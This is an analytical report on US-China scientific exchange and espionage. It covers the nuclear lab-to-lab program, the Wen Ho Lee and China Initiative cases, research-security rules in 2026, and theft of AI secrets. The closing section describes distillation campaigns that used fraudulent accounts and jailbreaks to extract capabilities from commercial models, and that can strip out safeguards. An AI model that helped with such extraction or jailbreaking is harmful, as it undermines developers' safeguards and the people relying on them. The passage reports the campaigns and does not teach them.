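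The agencies were much more cautious than the committee about what China had done with the information. They did not know whether China had acquired any blueprints. They thought it had more likely used American information to guide its own designs than to copy a warhead, and they had not seen it modernize its deployed missiles as a result.

China had learned from espionage, contacts with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, but the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. CBS News reported at the time that some valuable weapons information had come from open conferences and scientific exchanges. The Corson panel had heard more reassuring evidence in 1982, when Admiral Inman said that scientific exchange accounted for a small percentage of Soviet gains. Hecker writes that Jeremiah's panel still advised against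 abandoning scientific contacts and called for a separate study of their benefits and drawbacks.

### The Stanford rebuttal

In December 1999 a group of scholars and former officials answered the Cox committee in detail in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), accusing the committee of factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had served on the Corson panel, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons, and Di Capua's paper is another chapter.

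Panofsky pointed out that the Defense Department and its contractors also held information on the W-88, so the leak need not have come from a laboratory. The committee listed three computer codes as Chinese acquisitions, but Panofsky identified them as reactor engineering codes available worldwide. The committee's notes on warhead theft cited a meeting between China's premier and a group of physicists. Panofsky, who was there, wrote that they had discussed only the funding of basic physics. He assumed that Chinese officials questioned their scientists after trips abroad, as American officials generally questioned theirs, but he saw no evidence that the visitors had broken accepted norms.

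His argument about the military consequences is less convincing. He wrote that no responsible designer would put a warhead based on stolen information into service without testing it, and that China had signed the test ban. But China conducted a series of tests between 1992 and 1996, and any information it had acquired by then could have influenced them. Hecker cites a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who describes those tests as a systematic effort to develop lighter, smaller and safer warheads. Hecker thinks this fits the intelligence agencies' view, but adds that public evidence does not show how much the stolen information helped.

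Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the exchange had helped China's weapons program. Panofsky went further and wrote that the committee had not linked any specific loss to open scientific exchanges. That overlooks the committee's account of a scientist who leaked information through an analogy. The committee used "lab-to-lab" for both the 1980s contacts and the later program, so the leak may predate the controls. The public record thus contains one described leak, of unknown date and value, and a claim about secret examples that outsiders cannot check.

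### The case of Wen Ho Lee

Investigators looking for the source of the W-88 leak settled on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Energy Department investigators had compared the people who worked on the warhead with those who had traveled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 they had a suspect who had hosted Chinese visitors. This method could only identify someone with Chinese contacts, so its result is not evidence that those contacts caused the leak.

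The government fired Lee in March 1999, two days after *The New York Times* reported the suspicions. Nine months later, prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer. They did not charge him with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him and released him.

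Hecker thinks Wen Ho Lee's plea understates security violations that he calls "egregious". But Lee could have moved the files without meeting a visitor. Hecker also writes that nobody has proved the sensational accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The exception is Peter Lee, who admitted passing on secrets while working there, but no one has publicly established who leaked the W-88 information.

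### What the Americans learned

Americans collected information on these visits too. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels, asked for some rock cores and took them home for Los Alamos to analyze. The strength of an explosion's seismic waves depends on the surrounding rock, so the samples could help American analysts estimate the size of Chinese tests from far away. The Chinese testing institute later refused the mining project to protect the same kind of information.

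In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and several of the academy's sites, including Mianyang. John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons program, and his wife Adele, a chemist, were weapons scientists. The other three, Danny Stillman, Terry Hawkins and Robert Daniel, knew about weapons but had ties to American analysis of foreign intelligence. Hecker writes that the Chinese hosts knew that only the Hopkinses were weapons scientists and still gave the group extraordinary access. If three of five Chinese visitors to Los Alamos had similar ties, American security officers would surely have called the trip an intelligence-collection effort. When Chinese officials asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused.

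In 1994 Los Alamos concluded from these contacts that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a basic safety feature, so an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. Hecker's group learned more in Mianyang that October, including how much independence the academy had and how primitive its facilities were. After the 1997 export workshop, the US embassy described the exchange as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex, according to Prindle.

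The access had limits, however. During Hecker's week in Mianyang, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling him. His hosts had said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. According to Zhang's history, the October test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to build missiles carrying several warheads each. This lends some support to the Cox committee's complaint that Chinese scientists had misled Americans about their aims.

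Hecker believes China most wanted to learn how American laboratories attracted talented people, organized research and checked computer codes against experiments. The academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Investigators looking for stolen designs would have missed this kind of learning, and a rule against discussing classified information would not have prevented it. But laboratory visits were only one source of this knowledge, since many Chinese scientists had studied or worked at American universities.

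### The end of the program and its cost

China began to withdraw in February 1999, after some of the Cox report's conclusions had come out but before the report was published. Chinese agencies told the American steering committee that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait. They also postponed visits and pulled out of an arms-control meeting at one of the laboratories. The Chinese government then cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, while American agencies and members of Congress discouraged attempts to restore it.

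The House Select Committee had complained that nobody had properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against their benefits. It asked five agencies to examine the risks by 1 July 1999, but by then little of the exchange programme remained. The scientists lost several projects planned for that year: joint work on detecting nuclear tests, the installation of an accounting technique at a Chinese fuel plant, and discussions of how inspectors could verify a halt in the production of bomb material.

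In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, his Chinese counterpart, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The letter mattered to Qian personally. Chinese colleagues told Hecker that many people in China had believed the Cox committee and had come to see the country's weapons pioneers as thieves.

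Cooperation resumed without the weapons designers. In May 2005, almost seven years after the first demonstration, Los Alamos led another demonstration on much the same subject at the same institute near Beijing. American and Chinese specialists then improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near 2008 Olympic venues. In 2014 Zhang was still urging the two governments to restart the laboratory exchange with less sensitive activities (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014). According to Hecker, the exchange had still not recovered in 2026.

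The exchange's effect on security at China's weapons sites is hard to judge. Hecker writes in one place that the Americans do not know how much their methods spread to those sites after 1999, and in another that cooperation greatly improved security at all of them. It is clearer that when the exchange ended, the Americans lost the direct contact they had with Chinese weapons designers through the laboratories.

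Unofficial contacts lasted longer. The academy continued to meet American academics and a committee of the US National Academies while it refused to deal with the laboratories. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he organized workshops with some of the same Chinese scientists. He also compared notes with them after each of his seven trips to North Korea, and he believes this helped both governments assess that country's nuclear program.

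China's weapons scientists also began working with Russian weapons laboratories in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. According to Hecker, that cooperation has focused on science relevant to nuclear weapons, with little sign of the security and accounting work the Americans had wanted to promote.

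## US agency warnings and the university prosecutions

After 1999, American suspicion of scientific contact with China spread from the weapons laboratories to the universities. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department charged a series of professors under its China Initiative. Intelligence agencies still give academics much the same warnings that motivated the program. The prosecutions help test those warnings, because the government had to support its charges with evidence in court.

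### The 2025 bulletin for academics

The most detailed recent warning is *Safeguarding Academia*, which the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) published in August 2025. NCSC calls China's ruling party and intelligence services the "broadest, most active, and persistent espionage threat" to the United States. It also says no other nation has targeted Western research as aggressively, but gives no figures comparing China with Russia or any other country.

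NCSC mentions AI mainly in lists, such as its list of fields in which China tries to recruit American experts, which also includes quantum technology, semiconductors, optics, hypersonics and energy systems. It also warns that foreign governments exploit AI research to suppress vulnerable groups. But none of the people named in its cases worked on AI, and it doesn't mention AI safety dialogues in its descriptions of the threats or its travel advice.

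Like DCSA and its training center, NCSC lists requests for peer reviews and conference papers as forms of elicitation. It also warns that a contact may suggest moving the conversation away from official channels, a stranger may offer a grant, or a real or fictitious company may hire a scientist as a short-term consultant. Consulting looks like the most serious of these for AI researchers, because the client pays for hours of directed questions and the scientist may never learn who that client is. NCSC warns that consultants can help an adversary decide which research directions to pursue.

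An unsolicited invitation is only weak evidence that a foreign collector is involved. Suppose, for illustration, that a collector is behind 1 in every 1,000 invitations, and that all of the collectors' invitations are unsolicited, compared with half of the honest ones. An unsolicited invitation would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of coming from a collector. A request for unpublished results over a private account is a better reason to call the security office, because honest colleagues are much less likely to make one.

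Most of the bulletin's cases do not concern elicitation. The clearest exception is an aerospace professor in Michigan who accepted a Chinese student who said she came from a civilian institution. She actually belonged to a college for military officers, and the professor said she pressed him for sensitive information. NCSC does not say whether he gave her any.

Ji Chaoqun's case is another example of spotting and recruitment. China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, recruited him before he left to study in the United States and told him to collect information on American aerospace engineers it might approach. He did not need to attend a conference to find them. Ji later joined the US Army and planned to apply to the CIA or FBI, but the authorities arrested him first.

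Most of the other university cases involving China concern undeclared money and jobs. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, signed a contract in 2017 with the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government program that recruits experts from abroad. The contract promised him about $143,000 for living costs, $573,000 for research and a salary of $86,000. Lewis told his university that he needed leave to care for a newborn child, then spent nearly all of the autumn of 2018 in China. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to a fraud worth $20,189. NCSC also cites three universities that each paid about $300,000 to $700,000 because they had not disclosed their researchers' foreign funding.

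Officials can be careless in describing such cases. In *AFOSI, NCSC, partners alert academia to foreign threats*, which publicized the bulletin for the Air Force's investigators, Brading wrote that a visiting researcher at Stanford had lied about ties to the Chinese military. This appears to be a visa-fraud case that prosecutors dropped in July 2021 without a trial.

NCSC's advice for conferences is more useful than its list of warning signs. The center advises travelers to decide beforehand which parts of their research they will discuss, to notice who wants further contact, and to use a different phone and email account on the trip. A one-page companion guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also warns against "oversharing at conferences" and lists working odd hours as a possible sign of theft. Odd hours are weak evidence of theft, as was the heavy library use that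 American officials held against Soviet visitors.

### Warnings from Britain and the Five Eyes

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about online job sites. According to the Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, Chinese military intelligence officers pose as recruiters for consultancies outside China and advertise work for foreign-policy or defense analysts. They rank applicants by likely access to sensitive information and ask for a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's foreign relations. Later they say the client wants more privileged material, and they usually move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

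The agencies warn people with security clearances, military personnel, and people with only indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think tank staff. The warnings do not mention AI, but many organizers of AI safety dialogues work at think tanks and know officials, so they are similar to the people the recruiters want. An intelligence service that can reach them through a job advertisement has less need to attend their meetings.

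British guidance issued with the warning repeats the point about aggregation. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* quotes it as saying that a person's insights and contacts can become valuable "pieces of the jigsaw". China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegations were "entirely fabricated". Jarvis (2026), the British security minister, told Parliament the next day that Britain would still engage with China on matters of mutual benefit.

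When MI5, Britain's domestic security service, briefed the leaders of more than 70 universities in February 2026, the main subject was foreign attempts to shape or censor research and teaching, according to the UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*. The announcement does not name a country or mention AI. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* adds that MI5 cited Chinese agents who used LinkedIn and money to recruit staff and students. The BBC's *Foreign states targeting UK universities, MI5 warns* covered an earlier briefing for 24 vice-chancellors, which dealt with the more familiar danger that states would target advanced research to strengthen their militaries and economies.

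Censorship could also damage a safety exchange even if no secrets were lost. A Western university that depends on Chinese partners might, for instance, leave AI-assisted surveillance out of a joint research agenda to avoid offending them.

### The China Initiative in numbers

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018, mainly to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In 2020 Christopher Wray, the FBI director, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. That is almost 900 a year, far more than reached court.

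The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so reporters counted the cases themselves. In December 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases, about a quarter, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. A growing share concerned "research integrity", which mostly meant undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. In 2020 these made up 16 of 31 new cases. Almost 90 percent of defendants were of Chinese heritage.

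Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. That figure makes the program look somewhat weaker than it was, because many cases were still pending and some defendants lived in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The mix of charges is better evidence about espionage. *Scientists as spies*, a later study of the Thousand Talents Plan, found a similar pattern in the life sciences. It concludes that the cases show a clear problem with the disclosure of foreign contracts, but that only one of those involving life scientists was a confirmed case of economic espionage. The others centered on false statements and concealment.

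In February 2022, after a review, the Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" and returned to its original emphasis on economic espionage and trade secrets (ASEE Prism, 2022). By then the program was so unpopular that prosecutors in two cases had asked judges to bar any mention of it in court, expecting defense lawyers to use it to win sympathy.

### Charles Lieber

The best-known person convicted was Charles Lieber, a nanoscience pioneer who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. His research group did more than $15 million of work for American agencies, including the Pentagon, between 2008 and 2019. According to NCSC, he became a "Strategic Scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology without telling Harvard, and took part in the Thousand Talents Plan from at least 2012 to 2015. His contract provided a salary of up to $50,000 a month, living expenses of up to $150,000 and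 about $1.5 million for joint research.

In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying to federal authorities about these ties and of failing to report income from Wuhan. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine, and ordered him to repay $33,600 in tax.

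Two years later Lieber, whom another Chinese university had earlier paid in secret for his expertise, openly took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's international graduate school in Shenzhen, which gave him its highest faculty honor. NCSC presents this as an example of talent poaching. Critics of the prosecutions can argue that his conviction pushed him to China, since it left him little prospect of resuming his American career.

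The Lieber case has limited bearing on safety exchanges. Lieber hid a paid job with contractual duties, whereas a researcher who attends an announced workshop and reports the trip to an employer is not being paid or hiding anything. The risk would rise if a contact from the workshop later offered a paid appointment, but requiring participants to declare such offers would remove much of that added risk.

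### Three cases that collapsed

FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for Energy Department money. Within days almost 200 people signed a colleague's letter supporting him, and MIT paid for his defense, according to The Wire China. The university said that a Chinese research agreement cited by prosecutors was with MIT itself, not with Chen personally. In January 2022 the government dropped the charges, after Energy Department officials indicated that the application had not required him to disclose the affiliations.

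FBI agents watched Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for almost two years without finding evidence of spying. Prosecutors then charged him with concealing a post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, whose grantees may not use its money for bilateral work with China. At his trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted having given others false information about Hu. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September a judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA. Investigators had started with Hu's suspected Chinese connections and then looked for a crime, as they had with Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos two decades earlier.

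The longest of the failed prosecutions was that of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. The government charged him in 2019 with hiding a position at Fuzhou University in China. In April 2022 a jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September because Tao had done the research the grants paid for, so nobody had lost money or property. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the remaining conviction, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that the false statement could have influenced any funding decision.

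None of the three was accused of giving China secret information. No court examined whether anything useful reached China through their work, so the cases cannot rule that out. But they do show that suspicion could far exceed the evidence, even when the FBI had years to investigate.

### What prosecutions leave out

Defenders of the warnings argue that criminal cases are a poor measure of loss because much of the transfer is legal or goes undetected. NCSC makes part of this argument in its bulletin. It acknowledges that joining a talent program is not in itself illegal, and it argues that recruiting a top expert can be worth more to a rival than acquiring the technology. It also cites a Chinese advance in refueling nuclear reactors, which it attributes largely to publicly available American research. NCSC's source is a MailOnline article, and a technical source would be more persuasive, but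 if the account is right, China gained a lead without breaking any law.

Jeffrey Stoff took this argument further in testimony to a Senate committee (*Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff*, 2025). He had spent 18 years in government, partly studying how China acquires technology, and resigned in frustration in 2021. He testified that focusing on criminal cases misses most of the problem, because China's methods rarely involve its security services and often break no espionage or theft law. He called the official message that China steals secrets from academia "misleading and misguided".

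This is a problem for both the agencies and their critics. If Stoff is right, a briefing about spies at conferences prepares scientists for the less common danger. Choosing which institutions to work with matters more, and American universities often lack the Chinese-language staff to choose well.

*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) tried to measure the most dangerous part of this collaboration, which is American co-authorship with people at laboratories that China itself designates as defense laboratories. It found 45 such laboratories and almost 1,800 co-authored papers from January 2019 to July 2025. Of these papers, 313 acknowledged US federal funding, worth at least $943.5 million. Nearly 72 percent of the money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly pays for early-stage research. Most of the laboratories leave the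 word "defense" out of their English names, so an American partner may not recognize what they are.

These figures measure contact between researchers and are a poor guide to what China obtained. The $943.5 million is the amount American researchers received. Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that co-authorship reveals little about what each side contributed. About a third of the papers involved just three laboratories that work on aerospace materials. Stoff's team included AI in its sample of sensitive fields but did not single out AI safety.

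The argument about know-how is stronger, because a collaborator sees the failed attempts that a published paper leaves out. The transfer of know-how also worried the Corson panel's intelligence briefers. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, adds an argument about reciprocity. The committee says that scientific openness rests on mutual trust, but that Chinese institutions put the state's economic and military goals first.

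Espionage that goes undetected or uncharged is harder to assess. Prosecutors sometimes avoid charges that would expose a source, and the agencies have published nothing that would let outsiders judge how large the hidden losses are.

### Costs to American science

Critics argue that the warnings and prosecutions have done damage. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, write that scientific collaboration between the United States and China has fallen sharply since 2017, even in fields far from military use. They blame vague rules that leave scientists guessing which projects are safe, and severe penalties for guessing wrong. They also argue that the United States is losing track of Chinese research just as China takes the lead in subjects such as chemistry.

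The timing makes it difficult to determine what caused the decline in collaboration. The decline began a year before the China Initiative, and the pandemic later stopped most travel. China's own restrictions may also have contributed.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) surveyed Chinese-origin scientists in the United States and found that most felt a chilling effect from possible investigation. Some were considering leaving the country, especially junior faculty and holders of federal grants. Engineers and computer scientists were particularly likely to consider not applying for federal grants. If they stop applying, the government also loses influence over their work, because most of its research-security rules apply through grants.

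A high share of recent hires does not by itself show that political tension has driven older professors out of American universities. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examines 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at these universities and treats the fact that about half had joined the faculty in the previous seven years as a sign of such departures. But the paper also reports that the group had grown by about 10 percent a year since 2000. At that rate it would double in a little over seven years, so about half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left. The paper also cites research that dates the rise in departures to 2010, well before the prosecutions.

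The most plausible harm to AI safety is the loss of people who can connect the two research communities. Chinese-born professors at American universities can often follow both without an interpreter, but they are also the most likely to decline an invitation to Beijing after reading about Gang Chen's case. No study has measured how often this happens in AI safety.

### The rules in December 2026

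Most of the rules added since President Reagan's directive of 1985 attach conditions to federal research money. Stoff's testimony describes three that were in place by January 2025:

- Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must certify that they have a research security program. It has to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and insider threats, and export controls where relevant. The requirement comes from the presidential memorandum of January 2021.
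- The Wolf Amendment bars recipients of NASA money from using it for bilateral work with China or Chinese institutions. It exempts exchanges that include at least one other country.
- Section 238 of the defense authorization law for 2025 denies Pentagon money for fundamental research to American institutions that collaborate with certain listed Chinese entities.

NCSC adds that researchers may have to stay out of "malign" foreign talent programs to take part in federally funded projects.

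On 8 July 2026 the NSF announced that its grants may no longer support collaboration with organizations on any of 12 US government restriction lists. Senior researchers on a grant will also have to give up any post at a listed organization, and any research support from one, while the grant lasts, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the agency had previously weighed risks case by case. The NSF plans to apply the ban fully in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October, and had started applying it before then, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*.

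The ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. UCSF, a medical university in California, points out that the lists come from different laws with different purposes, so an organization's presence on one does not by itself show what it did. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, from the law firm Steptoe, warns that mistakes could lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it through false statements.

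The Pentagon has also extended its research blacklist to some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (China Daily, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. By October the reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

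In May the White House budget office published a proposal for a much broader rule that would limit foreign collaboration across the whole government, with the Wolf Amendment as its model. *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reports that the rule was still a proposal on 7 December. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, according to *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (China Daily, 2026). *The Washington Post* analyzed a sample of 50,000 and found at least 88 percent opposed. In August the Senate passed a temporary funding bill that blocks the rule until 11 December.

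Steven Kivelson, a physicist at Stanford, told China Daily that he needs direct contact with Chinese experimenters because they lead the world in much of his field. He considers theft "a nonissue" for most university research, since Stanford bans classified work and most proprietary work on its campus. Neither his argument nor the Corson panel's similar one covers company laboratories.

Members of Congress have also sought a permanent law. In February 2026, Stoff and colleagues urged Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to people and institutions that collaborate with listed entities controlled by foreign adversaries. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a US House of Representatives bill drafted in May 2026, would directly ban certain federally funded research relationships.

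Some critics of these measures would also restrict AI. Wagner and Simon propose sorting research into green, yellow and red fields by the kind, likelihood and severity of the harm that collaboration might cause. A field is red if at least two of these are high, or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. They provisionally place AI in red, which would limit it to classified or American-only work, though they suggest that theoretical machine learning might later move to yellow or green. Until someone separates that work from the rest of AI, their scheme would leave less room for joint AI safety research than the 1985 directive does.

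Other Western governments have chosen lighter rules. Canada refuses federal grants for work with listed institutions in sensitive fields, Stoff testified, but universities may pay for such work themselves. Britain relies more on advice, and a government team helps universities judge foreign partnerships. In November 2025 Britain also chose four fields for closer scientific cooperation with China, according to RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*. AI is not among the four, which are climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture.

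How much the rules affect an American professor's safety exchange depends largely on who pays and who the Chinese partner is. The new ban clearly covers an NSF-funded experiment with a colleague at a listed university. It probably doesn't cover a privately funded trip to a track II dialogue, because it applies to research done with the agency's money. The budget office's proposal could reach further, because it would also restrict conferences, as Salem (2026) reports in *New Trump administration rules on federal science funding*. If the final version keeps the Wolf Amendment's exemption, organizers could reduce the problem by including scientists from a third country.

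An engineer at a private AI company with no federal research grant falls outside nearly all these conditions, though export controls can still apply to unpublished technology.

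## How secrets have leaked from American AI companies

AI secrets already leak from American companies, so the risk added by a safety exchange depends partly on how easily they leak without it. Most of the public evidence concerns employees who copy files and rivals who put millions of questions to a released model, then train their own models on the answers.

### Linwei Ding's files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential documents on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored data transfers, but copying the text through Notes helped him avoid immediate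 detection.

Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a smaller figure of "more than two thousand pages", which seems to cover only the material that contained trade secrets.

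The trade secrets concerned the hardware and software for training AI models, not the models themselves. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor who used them would still have needed chips, a data center and a team to train a model, but could have saved a lot of engineering work.

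In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of a young Beijing company called Rongshu emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program, invested in it for a 7 percent stake. In one document, Zhisuan cited its team's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

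Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He then downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On 29 December Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It searched his network history and found the old uploads, 19 months after the first one. Security cameras had recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge, at his request, on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

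This account involves no safety exchange or academic visit, but it doesn't explain how Rongshu's chief executive found Ding. Prosecutors said the company was already courting him when the thefts began, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), so they may have been in contact earlier than the emails show.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

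In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only economic espionage requires prosecutors to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

The prosecutors' evidence of that link came mostly from the autumn of 2023. Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power, and he hoped to work with two state-controlled organizations on an AI supercomputer and custom chips. But he had copied the files between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. At a hearing that Courthouse News covered, Judge Vince Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding might have planned it from the beginning,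 and that his download in December was part of the same crime. The judge answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. No evidence at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give it the secrets. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

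On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

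In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The acquittal did not prevent this, because the law the department used covers foreign companies involved in major thefts of American trade secrets. The Chinese government strongly objected to the sanctions.

The best-known AI theft is therefore not a proven case of Chinese state espionage, although people still cite it as one. That distinction matters less for judging the damage. If Zhisuan had built its platform and sold it to Chinese agencies, the agencies would have benefited whatever Ding intended in 2022, and China's intelligence law would have given the state a way to ask for more. It is less clear that anyone in China ever received the files. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer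 told the jury, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The public evidence shows that the files reached Ding's own account and computer and that he advertised what he knew, but not that he delivered the files to anyone.

Employees take secrets to American competitors too. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he was due to join OpenAI. Outsiders have also broken in. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

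### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation lets a developer train its own model to imitate another without help from an employee or a break-in. The developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", and records the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the "student", so that the student gives a higher probability to the teacher's answer to each prompt. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new prompts much as the teacher would. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's rules.

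Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything. This low average helps explain why a company might have trouble telling such accounts from ordinary customers.

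The three campaigns differed greatly in size. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Both focused on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1 percent of the total, and sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

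Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, soon took up the accusation in a White House memo of 23 April. He said foreign groups, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he said they also used "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He warned that the resulting models seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that copying can strip out safeguards. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

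On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three companies. According to MeriTalk, the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

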